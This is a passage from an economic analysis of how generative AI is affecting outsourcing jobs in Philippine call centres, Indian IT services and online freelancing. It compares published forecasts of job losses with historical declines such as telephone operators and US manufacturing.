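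Revenue figures suggest that AI had not yet changed Philippine call centres much by 2025. CXAP's revenue rose from $31.7 billion to $33.9 billion that year, and revenue per worker rose by about 3%, roughly in line with American inflation. Revenue per worker would have risen far more if agents were handling 15% more cases at the old price per case. But clients may have been charged less per case, so agents could have become much more productive without bringing in more money.

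AI may also make it easier to send work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across countries more easily when software removes language barriers. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson found that machine translation of eBay listings had raised international exports by 17.5%. The support-agent study found that the assistant improved the written English of agents outside the United States. Philippine call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an American average of about $2,866, so a tool that makes their work more alike gives clients another reason to move it to the Philippines. The same software could therefore be removing some agents' jobs in the United States while adding others in the Philippines.

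### India's largest IT companies

India's five largest IT services companies are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Their combined headcount has alternated between growth and decline each year since 2023. In the table, the figures for two of the years come from IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative*, and the half-year figure comes from Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The first year's loss is less reliable because it comes from Multibagg AI, which collects market commentary.

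| Period | Net change in headcount |
|---|---|
| Year to March 2024 | about −69,000 |
| Year to March 2025 | +12,718 |
| Year to March 2026 | −7,389 |
| April to September 2026 | +16,055 |

These companies employ well over a million people, so the loss in the year to March 2026 was less than 1%. It came mainly from TCS, whose headcount fell by 23,460 while the other four together added about 16,000. Wipro alone added about 8,800, according to Business Today (2026).

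TCS announced in mid-2025 that it would lay off about 2% of its staff, or some 12,000 people. Its headcount fell 5% in six months, from 613,069 at the end of June to 582,163 at the end of December, a rate that would have halved its workforce in under seven years. TCS then declared the layoffs complete and began hiring again, and by September 2026 it employed 598,056 people (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). It had regained just over half of the loss in nine months.

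The company's headcount fell by a net 19,755 between July and September 2025, according to The Wire, which puts layoffs at about 12,260. Reports of nearly 20,000 layoffs seem to confuse the two figures. The company said that the restructuring did not explain the whole decline, and People Matters also attributes it to voluntary departures and stricter rules for staff without a project.

Layoffs were the smaller part of turnover at TCS. IANS's *TCS attrition edges up to 13.7 pc in Q4 FY26* reports that 13.7% of staff left in the year to March 2026. That is roughly 80,000 of about 600,000 people, so the 12,000 layoffs equalled less than two months of ordinary departures.

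The five companies' headcount is a poor guide to Indian employment as a whole. Nasscom estimates that the country's technology industry gained 135,000 people in the year these companies lost about 7,000, so other employers must have added about 142,000. Those employers include smaller contractors, product companies and captive centres, but the industry total doesn't show how much each group added. Some of the work that TCS lost may have moved to its clients' own centres in India.

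Captive centres are also growing in the Philippines, where Ammachchi credits them with more than 20,000 new jobs so far. IBPAP's figures imply that they employ around 260,000 people there, so Ammachchi's number presumably covers only recent arrivals.

### Who is losing work in Indian IT

The totals are stable, but the companies now want different workers. Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience than they were replacing. The losses were in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support, where AI reduces the need for routine work. IT hiring overall had fallen by 3%, but hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year. Sharma doubted that the people being laid off had the skills for those jobs.

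Graduates have done better at some of these companies than at the client firms in Raymond and Dillon's study, which mostly cut junior hiring. Recent graduates made up 60 to 65% of the net new staff at India's five largest IT services companies in the six months to September 2026, according to the research firm UnearthInsight. TCS hired about 24,000 graduates in those six months. Wipro hired only 1,000, although it planned to match last year's 7,500.

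One possible reason is that suppliers under pressure to lower their prices prefer cheaper staff. A client firm with a few programmers may replace a junior with software, while a contractor with thousands on fixed-price work can save more by replacing people who have ten years' experience with graduates who use the same software. This is a guess, and six months of hiring is a short period to judge from. TCS also used more subcontractors, who don't appear in its headcount, during those months.

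AI has probably had a clearer effect on prices than on jobs so far. A BNP Paribas India analysis of 15 companies found that clients were demanding a share of the productivity gains from AI (Prokerala, *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28*, 2026). This was shrinking the companies' older business, while AI projects brought in new work. Revenue per employee still rose by 3 to 4% at TCS, Infosys and HCLTech in the year to March 2026 (Chaubey, *TCS, Infosys, HCLTech Lead 3–4% Rise in Revenue Per Employee in FY26*, 2026). If prices fell over the same period, output per employee rose by more than that.

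### Freelancers had no contracts to slow the change

A company that wants a product description or a logo can hire a freelancer within hours on a website such as Upwork or Fiverr, for work that may last a day. To stop buying, the company doesn't have to wait for a contract to expire or reorganise a department. It can just not post the next job. If contracts and office routines are what delay automation, freelancers should have felt its effects first.

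On one leading freelancing platform, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for work that depends more on manual effort. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. These figures come from *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), as summarised in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026).

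As in the China shock studies, the relative fall may be larger or smaller than the absolute one. If posts for manual work rose by 10% over the same months, a relative fall of 21% would mean that posts for automatable work fell by 13% (1.10 × 0.79 = 0.87). Job posts are also a flow, like hiring, but they are the closest measure of employment for freelancers who need a new job every week.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) also found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both jobs and earnings. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025) found that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50% compared with its earlier trend. The fall was sharpest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for other skills grew, and the number of jobs building chatbots nearly tripled, so the platform as a whole did not shrink the way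 its writing section did.

Generative AI reduced some freelance work by a fifth in eight months, but call-centre headcount by only a twentieth in two and a half years. Contracts and reorganisation probably explain part of the difference, and so does the work itself. Early versions of ChatGPT could write a usable product description, but they could not look up a customer's account, issue a refund or talk on the telephone.

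### What the change looks like from Bangladesh

Naim Bin Hasan, a researcher at Syracuse University and a former freelancer, interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Most were students, and they worked mainly in design, software and marketing. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Thirteen were in both groups.

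Of the 16 who saw AI replacing work, 11 thought it mainly threatened other people. They named beginners, people who don't update their skills, simple tasks, or other occupations. A web developer said that AI was hurting graphic designers and writers but that web work was still in high demand. But in the platform data, Hui and colleagues found no sign that a strong record protected freelancers, and some evidence that the best freelancers suffered more than the rest.

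Several participants described falling prices. One said that his group of freelancers used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people were now doing it for $1 to $3. He first blamed inexperienced newcomers, then AI and design websites such as Canva. Another said that clients offered her less because they could do the work with AI. Clients could use this argument to bargain without having tried AI.

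Other clients do the first part of the work themselves. One developer reported that clients often build 60 to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and then hire someone fairly senior to finish it. Telephone callers similarly took over operators' work when they began to dial their own numbers, but these clients still need a person to complete the job. Doing the first part themselves also removes the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn.

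Hasan calls the pattern an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to stay ahead of those it might replace, but when competitors and clients use it too, the work looks easier and the price falls. The argument is reasonable, and it explains how a tool can make every worker faster without raising their pay. The evidence is thin, since only three of the 30 described price pressure directly and nobody said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan presents the bind as an idea to test against platform data on what clients pay for the same task over time.

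If this is right, job counts will miss much of the damage. A designer who used to make one logo a day for $5 and now makes three for $2 each is still working, has more clients and earns slightly more for three times the output. If clients don't want three times as many logos, two other designers have lost their work.

### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

AI arrived during an unusually bad period for technology employment. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022 and took them above 5% in 2023, which gave clients a reason to postpone large projects. Technical hiring at the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study also began to fall in March 2022, well before the firms could buy the AI assistant. Offshore employers had also hired at more than double their earlier pace during the pandemic.

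The Indian figures fit this explanation better than one based on AI. The big companies did worst in the year to March 2024, when few clients had adopted AI tools on a large scale. Analysts quoted by The Wire say that net hiring has been weak since the year to March 2022, mainly because of prolonged weak demand. For 2026, Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists economic uncertainty and political instability alongside pressure from AI on prices and productivity. The headcount figures give no reason to single out AI among these causes.

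The evidence that AI is causing job losses is stronger for call centres. If firms were correcting for a hiring boom, the losses should be worst at the start and then fade, but call-centre jobs have fallen faster over time. High interest rates should have hurt other office work too, but it kept growing in the middle-income countries in Revelio's data. Neither point proves that AI is the cause. Call centres may have hired more than other offices during the pandemic, when customers couldn't visit a branch or a shop, and so had more jobs to cut.

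Broader studies have found small effects or none. In June 2026, according to the Straits Times column, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and an International Labour Organization review concluded that large-scale displacement was still limited. A Stanford study of payroll records up to June found that workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen behind young workers in other occupations, mostly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The study presents this as an early description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

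These results are consistent with Revelio's. A loss of 2% a year in one occupation is far too small to see in national employment, and an industry with high turnover would start to shrink by hiring fewer young people.

### Washington's plans to bring call centres home

American politicians want some of the offshore jobs back. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced in 2025, would make companies notify the government before moving a call centre abroad. Companies that did so would go on a public list and lose access to new federal grants and loans. Agents would have to say where they were, and callers could ask for someone in the United States. The act was still a bill in November 2026, according to the Straits Times column.

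The Federal Communications Commission has made its own onshoring proposals. Because it regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, the proposals would presumably affect agents who answer calls for a company like Verizon more than those who work for a bank.

Neither plan can explain much of what has happened so far. The number of American customer service representatives has fallen and Philippine employment has risen, the reverse of what we would expect if American companies had been bringing call centres home in large numbers. If companies postpone expansions, as Punongbayan worries they will, they would do so in the next few years, and the lost growth would look just like the effect of AI.

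A law that made companies answer their calls in the United States could also encourage them to replace agents with software. They would pay about $2,900 a month for an agent there, compared with between $240 and $1,950 in the Philippines, so automating the job would save them more. Some of the jobs that left the Philippines might therefore never reach the United States.

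## How fast could AI shrink outsourcing, judged by the precedents?

Published forecasts of what AI will do to outsourcing jobs range from growth of 4% a year to the loss of nearly all call-centre work within about a year. Only the most extreme forecast has passed its date, and it was wrong. Most of the others end between 2028 and 2031. For now, we can only test them by asking whether jobs have ever disappeared as fast as they imply, and whether there is reason to expect AI to be different.

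### What forecasters have predicted since 2024

In April 2024 K. Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, told the Financial Times that AI would leave "minimal" need for call centres in as little as a year, according to Australian Financial Review's *AI could kill call centres, says boss of Tata IT business* (2024). If "minimal" means a tenth of the jobs, that is a 90% fall in a year, or a half-life of under four months. But Philippine contact centres ended 2025 with about 60,000 more workers than a year earlier, and worldwide headcount has fallen by only 5.3% since the end of 2023.

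Krithivasan's full answer was more careful than the headlines. CX Today quotes him as saying that "in an ideal phase" companies would receive very few calls, because software would predict a customer's problem and deal with it before the customer called. He didn't think the technology was ready yet, but thought it could be "maybe a year or so down the line". So he may have been predicting when the technology would be ready, not when the jobs would disappear. Readers of Blinder's work on offshorable jobs had confused the same two things. Krithivasan later told the Financial Times that he did not expect AI to disrupt the $300 billion outsourcing industry, according to Storyboard18.

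Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that some areas of work would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as the example, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He gave no date, so his forecast has no annual rate and no deadline to check it against. In May 2026 Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level white-collar jobs AI would have eliminated by then, though he thought it might still happen, as Fortune (2026) reported. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) treats this as a reversal, but it was a partial one, since Altman was talking about office jobs in general and did not withdraw the remark about customer support.

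The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla was more specific. Business Today's *‘IT, BPO services will disappear in the next 5 yrs’* (2026) quotes his prediction that this would happen "almost certainly within the next five years". If "disappear" means a 90% fall, the annual rate is

1 − 0.1^(1/5) = 37%

and the half-life is 1.5 years. At that rate, India's technology industry, with about 5.95 million workers, would lose 2.2 million of them in the first year. Instead, its five largest IT services companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026. Khosla's deadline is February 2031, so the losses could still come late, but they would have to be steeper. If employment is still flat in February 2027, the remaining four years would need a decline of 44% a year.

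Khosla also expects India to export AI-based services instead, so some workers might keep their jobs while their employers sell something else. He also said politics would slow AI in some countries, which doesn't fit well with "almost certainly".

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank, has a much milder bad scenario. Technology services shrink from 7.5–8 million jobs in 2023 to 6 million by 2031, or by 2.8 to 3.5% a year. Customer service shrinks from 2–2.5 million to 1.8 million, or by 1.3 to 4.0% a year. If India trains its workers and acts quickly, the two sectors grow to 10 million and 3.1 million instead. (The starting figures are broader than Nasscom's 5.95 million, so the industry has not already reached the bad outcome, as a careless comparison might suggest.)

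The roadmap, which NITI Aayog prepared with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG, argues for a national AI training programme, and the contrast between acting and not acting supports that argument. The bad scenario also seems to assume that the tools won't get much better. BCG observed software productivity gains of 10 to 20% in more than 35 client pilots. If the amount of work stayed constant, gains of that size would remove 9 to 17% of the jobs, not far short of the 20 to 25% in the scenario.

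IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing association, has already lowered its forecast. Its 2022 roadmap set a target of 2.5 million jobs by 2028, according to the Inquirer, and IBPAP was still repeating that number well after ChatGPT appeared, according to Philippine Star (2024). In July 2026, IBPAP (2026) replaced the target with a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million. From 1.9 million in 2025, the top of the range means growth of 4.0% a year and the bottom means a decline of 0.9% a year. But IBPAP also expects 1.96 million workers at the end of 2026, according to Sellers, and employment would then have to fall 2.8% a year to reach 1.85 million two years later.

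The original target required growth of 8.1% a year from 2022, which would have given the industry 1.83 million workers in 2024. It had 1.82 million, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026). The plan was on schedule for two years and fell behind only in 2025, so the economist Punongbayan may be too generous in describing the cut as partly a correction of an ambitious plan. IBPAP's president attributed the revision to AI adoption, changes in buyers' behaviour and competition from other countries, so how much of it was due to AI is unclear.

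Sellers also reports a forecast from the research firm Cavell, which expects the number of human contact-centre agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, or 2.4% a year. Cavell estimates that growth would be about 5% a year without automation. But Revelio's figures show that worldwide headcount was still falling in mid-2026, and faster than before.

### The forecasts beside the record

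The table ranks these forecasts with the main historical declines, from the fastest to the slowest. A plus sign means growth.

| Forecast or episode | Period | Change a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: call centres, Krithivasan | 2024–2025 | −90% | 0.3 years |
| Forecast: IT services and BPO, Khosla | 2026–2031 | −37% | 1.5 years |
| Mexican export assembly plants | 2000–2002 | −15.6% | 4.1 years |
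| Jamaican outsourcing | 2024–2026 | −10 to −18% | 3.4 to 6.6 years |
| Mexican garment plants | 2001–2005 | −10% | 6 to 7 years |
| US coal mining | 1979–2000 | −5.5% | 12 years |
| US manufacturing | 2000–2010 | −4.2% | 16 years |
| US medical transcription | 2005–2025 | −3.8% | 18 years |
| Forecast: Indian technology services, NITI Aayog, bad scenario | 2023–2031 | −2.8 to −3.5% | 19 to 25 years |
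| Forecast: Indian customer service, NITI Aayog, bad scenario | 2023–2031 | −1.3 to −4.0% | 17 to 53 years |
| Call centres worldwide | 2023–2026 | −2.2% | 32 years |
| US telephone operators | 1930–1940 | −1.7% | 39 years |
| Forecast: Philippine outsourcing, IBPAP, low end | 2025–2028 | −0.9% | 78 years |
| Forecast: contact-centre agents worldwide, Cavell | 2025–2029 | +2.4% | none |
| Philippine outsourcing | 2024–2025 | +3.7% | none |
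| Forecast: Philippine outsourcing, IBPAP, high end | 2025–2028 | +4.0% | none |

Khosla's rate is more than twice that of Mexico's export plants at their worst. At 15.6% a year, those plants would have taken nearly 14 years to lose 90% of their jobs, but their steep decline lasted only 17 months. NITI Aayog's forecast looks too mild compared with the precedents. NITI Aayog describes its projected loss of technology jobs as a worst case, but all six historical declines above it in the table were faster.

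The table omits freelancing because the platform data count new job posts, not people in work. The 21% relative fall in posts over eight months would be about 30% a year, close to Khosla's rate. So AI has already reduced demand that quickly in one market, where clients had no contracts to end and little to reorganise.

Individual employers have also cut that fast. Salesforce eliminated 44% of its customer service roles, and American cities lost most of their young telephone operators when AT&T automated their exchanges. The number of operators nationwide fell slowly because AT&T took almost sixty years to convert every city.

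Outsourcing would follow the same arithmetic. Suppose every client that switches to AI cuts 70% of its outsourced agents at once, and the clients switch at regular intervals over T years. The average annual rate of decline is then

1 − 0.3^(1/T)

which is 3.9% if the switching takes 30 years, 11% if it takes ten, and 33% if it takes three. Two people could agree completely about what AI does to a single call centre and still differ by a factor of eight about the industry. Most of the argument between "decades" and "years" is about T.

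### The case for decades

In Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They use "normal" to include electricity and the internet, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. Their argument is that a new technology has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about their work, lists four:

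- invention, such as a new way of training AI models
- innovation, when companies build products for a particular use
- adoption, when people and firms choose to use those products
- diffusion, when firms and governments change procedures, organisations, laws and norms to fit

Better models speed up the first stage directly and the others much less. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said this is because the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organisations can work out new ways of doing business.

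AT&T fits this account very well, since it took decades to convert its network even after its machines could match its operators. That timescale is harder to apply to call centres. Narayanan and Kapoor are predicting when AI will transform a whole economy, and a single client could replace most of its agents long before that. They also analyse highly consequential tasks separately from less consequential ones, and a good deal of outsourced work, such as telling a shopper where a parcel is, is less consequential.

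The emphasis of this argument has since changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they describe finding such a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, because people can often widen it. In medicine, for example, clinical trials may delay new drugs more than discovery does, so the useful question is how to make trials faster. A bank's approval process is also a bottleneck, and a bank that is losing money has good reason to shorten it.

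The most thorough historical evidence for slow change comes from Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*. They used census and survey data to divide American workers into about 20 occupation groups and followed each group's share of all jobs from 1880. They then added up the changes over each decade, whether up or down, into an index they call churn:

churn = sum over groups of |share at the end − share at the start|

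For example, sales occupations fell from 10.8% of jobs in 2012 to 9.1% in 2022, and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%. These changes add 1.7 + 1.4 = 3.1 percentage points to the index.

Deming and colleagues found that change in the mix of jobs had slowed. The years from 1940 to 1970 were the most turbulent, as farm work disappeared, railway jobs gave way to jobs in road transport, and office work grew. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest in the data, although they include the spread of the internet and the early growth of offshoring.

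Even the great shifts in employment were slow when measured year by year. Farming's share of employment fell from about 40% in 1880 to 3% in 1970, an average of 2.8% a year. Farmers were slow to adopt machines even when the machines had a huge advantage over human labour. Steam-powered machines made threshing more than a hundred times as productive, but farmers did not begin using them until the 1860s, decades after their invention, and mechanisation was not complete until the tractors of the 1910s and 1920s.

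Office work is a closer comparison to outsourced work. Clerks who handle billing, finance and information processing fell from 2% of American jobs in 1990 to 1.1% in 2024, a decline of 1.7% a year. Secretaries, typists and similar staff fell from 5.8% to 2.2%, or 2.8% a year. Some of that work moved to Manila and Bengaluru, so software probably replaced people more slowly than that.

These figures are shares of total employment, which was growing, so the number of jobs fell more slowly. Deming and colleagues see a possible early effect of AI, through online shops such as Amazon, in retail sales jobs, which fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023. That share fell 2.7% a year, but total employment grew 14.5% over the decade, so the number of jobs fell about 1.4% a year.

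The index is limited as a guide to outsourcing because it can stay low even when one occupation collapses. If an occupation with 2% of all jobs disappeared within ten years, churn would rise by at most 4 points, and by less if the workers moved to another job in the same group. Churn may also not stay low. When Deming and colleagues moved the end of their last period from 2019 to 2022, churn was higher than in any decade since the 1970s. The extra three years explain some of that, and the pandemic presumably explains more.

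### The case for years

AT&T had to manufacture switches and install them in buildings, whereas a bank can rent a chatbot over the network it already uses to reach outsourced workers in Manila. Altman told the Federal Reserve conference that OpenAI had expected banks to adopt its products late, but that some of its biggest early business customers were financial institutions, including Morgan Stanley.

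GitHub's Copilot is the best test of how much this helps, because large firms could add it to an existing contract. It reached 62% of them in two and a half years, whereas AT&T needed about eleven years to put dials on a third of its telephones. So T seems to be shorter for software. But buying Copilot was only what Narayanan and Kapoor call adoption. The drop in hiring was only about 2% of the technical workforce in the year after a contract review. Altman, who expects enormous change, partly agrees. He said society would need years to digest what AI could already do, even if it stopped improving.

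Clients have already documented the work they outsource, and contractors have recorded the calls and scored the results. A client can therefore test an AI system on thousands of old cases before using it with customers. Jamaica's job losses suggest that documentation speeds up such changes, since contractors could quickly move work they had already documented.

Medical transcription gives less support to the view that AI could shrink outsourcing quickly. Every assignment came with a recording and a finished text, so employers could measure a machine's mistakes exactly, yet the number of jobs nationally still fell by less than 4% a year. Hospitals could see from these records that speech recognition was making too many errors. The records could speed up job cuts only once the software was good enough, and hospitals did cut jobs faster after 2017 than before.

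A client can also drop a supplier without dismissing its own staff. Google gave Appen 59 days' notice, and agents in Montego Bay had no say when head offices moved their work. But in both cases, other people took over much or all of the work. These cases show how quickly a client can stop paying a supplier, not how quickly it can manage without people.

Revelio found that call-centre employment began to fall first in high-income countries, probably because American agents cost more. A client therefore saves more by automating their jobs, even if it has to dismiss them itself. If suppliers' staff were the easiest to cut, we would also expect offshore jobs to have gone first.

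### How good are the agents now?

The remaining argument for speed is that AI keeps improving. Altman claimed in 2025 that new customer support bots could do everything a company's human agents could, and that they did not make mistakes. He was describing his experience as a caller, and his company sells the technology. NITI Aayog reports that Klarna, a payments company, began rehiring human agents after finding that relying on chatbots alone lowered the quality of its service. Salesforce, by contrast, cut nearly half its support roles. The difference suggests that results still depend heavily on the kind of problem customers have and on what a company lets its software do.

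Estimates for programming are even further apart. Altman said that programmers were reporting a tenfold increase in productivity, while BCG's pilots found 10 to 20%. Both could be right if the tenfold figure covers only writing code and BCG's covers the whole job. If writing code takes half of a programmer's time and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole job still takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so output rises by only 82%. BCG found gains of 15 to 25% in coding, testing and documentation, but at most 10% in working out what the client wants and deploying the finished program. For simple applications, the overall gain could reach 50 or 60%.

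The pilots are at least a year old, and programming agents have improved a lot since. Kapoor and colleagues say AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results a computer can easily check but is falling behind on open-ended ones. When they had agents carry out AI research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

This distinction helps predict which outsourced jobs are most exposed. It is much easier to check whether a program passes its tests or an invoice matches the order than whether an agent dealt fairly with an angry customer. Job losses in India fit this pattern. Recruiters there report cuts in manual testing, software maintenance and basic technical support, while specialised hiring grows.

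It is also unclear whether AI will cost less than offshore agents. Gartner predicts that by 2030, resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore agents cost today, according to Sellers. Altman said that the price of a given amount of machine intelligence had been falling more than tenfold each year, and he expected this to continue for at least five more years. They could both be right, because a bank also pays to connect the system to its records, supervise it and deal with its mistakes, and cheaper computing does little to reduce those costs. But if Altman is right about the trend, computing itself is unlikely to keep the price above $3.

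### Where the precedents stop helping

Most of the machines in the earlier episodes did one job and barely improved at it while they were being adopted. A telephone exchange that AT&T installed in 1925 still only connected calls in 1927. Speech recognition improved while hospitals were adopting it, but somebody still had to check the text it produced. AI systems improve every few months, and a client may receive the improvements as updates to a system it has already approved.

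This makes the present rate of decline a poor guide to the future, even if the technology improves steadily. Suppose a bank's chatbot resolves 20% of calls in its first year, 40% in its second, 60% in its third and 80% in its fourth. Out of every 100 calls, people would handle 80, then 60, 40 and 20. The chatbot improves by the same amount each year, but human work falls by 20%, then 25%, 33% and 50%. A forecaster who extended the first year's rate would expect people to handle 41 calls in the fourth year, about twice the actual number. We can't tell from the table's historical rates whether chatbots will follow such a path or get stuck at 40% because the remaining calls are too difficult.

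Workers in earlier transitions could also move to jobs that the same change didn't threaten. Young women who might have become telephone operators became secretaries, and new jobs in American towns exposed to Chinese imports were often in hospitals and schools. AI may reduce hiring in the sales and office jobs that many former call-centre agents take. Manual work would be safer for a while, though Altman expected robots to become a major problem for workers within three to seven years, and Khosla expects this in about five.

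The effect on the speed of decline is less obvious than the effect on the workers. If agents can't find other office jobs, fewer of them will resign, and employers that want to shrink will have to rely more on layoffs. Agents may also accept lower pay, which would reduce the savings from replacing them with software.

### What would change the pace

A recession could bring many of the delayed decisions forward at once. American factories lost 1.0% of their jobs a year in the calm years from 2004 to 2007, but 5.3% a year around the 2001 recession and 8.1% a year from the end of 2007. If job losses in call centres sped up by the same multiples, they would rise from 2.2% a year to roughly 12 to 18% for as long as the slump lasted. Host countries might escape some of that. Employment in India and the Philippines kept growing through the recession of 2008–09 because clients that needed to save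 money sent more work there, but in the next recession those clients might find software cheaper.

Proof that AI agents are reliable would also shorten the wait, particularly for banks and insurers. Cautious managers can use Klarna's reversal as an excuse to delay, but they would lose that excuse if a few large companies used AI agents for a year with no more complaints than before. AT&T's history suggests that such proof would remove only part of the delay.

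New suppliers that sell only AI could move faster than contractors that charge by the hour, because they have no hourly revenue to protect. The established firms are trying to move first. Storyboard18 reports that large Indian outsourcers are partnering with OpenAI and Anthropic to build tools for their clients.

Liability discourages companies from replacing human agents with AI. An agent who misunderstands the refund rules may mislead twenty customers before a supervisor notices, while a chatbot could give the same wrong answer to thousands. CX Today cites a Gartner warning that companies offering only digital service could face legal trouble. A rule that customers must be able to reach a person would keep the human share of calls above zero, though it would not save every job.

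Growth in demand could slow the decline more than anything else, at least in programming. Krithivasan argues that clients will spend what they save on new projects. "Every time there is a disruption, the work expands," he said, according to People Matters' *AI productivity gains won’t lead to headcount cuts, says TCS CEO*. Altman thinks the world wants a hundred or even a thousand times more software. If programmers become ten times as productive, a hundredfold rise in demand would require ten times as many of them, but a fivefold rise would put half of them out of work.

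Deming and colleagues explain when jobs are likely to survive rising productivity. As people get richer, they want more education and health care, but they don't eat much more, so farms needed fewer farmers as they became more productive. Demand for software may grow like demand for health care, but demand for help with lost parcels looks more like demand for food. Jobs can still disappear in a growing industry. The number of American telephone operators rose in the 1920s, while AT&T was already automating, and fell in the 1930s.

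Further offshoring can protect jobs in the host countries for a time, even if total demand for agents falls. If Gartner is right about the $3, a client with expensive staff in Ohio might do better to move the calls to Manila than to automate them. But Nearshore Americas points out that the bottom of IBPAP's new range is below the industry's current headcount. The number of American jobs that can move is also limited, and as they move or disappear, fewer remain to offset the cuts in Manila.
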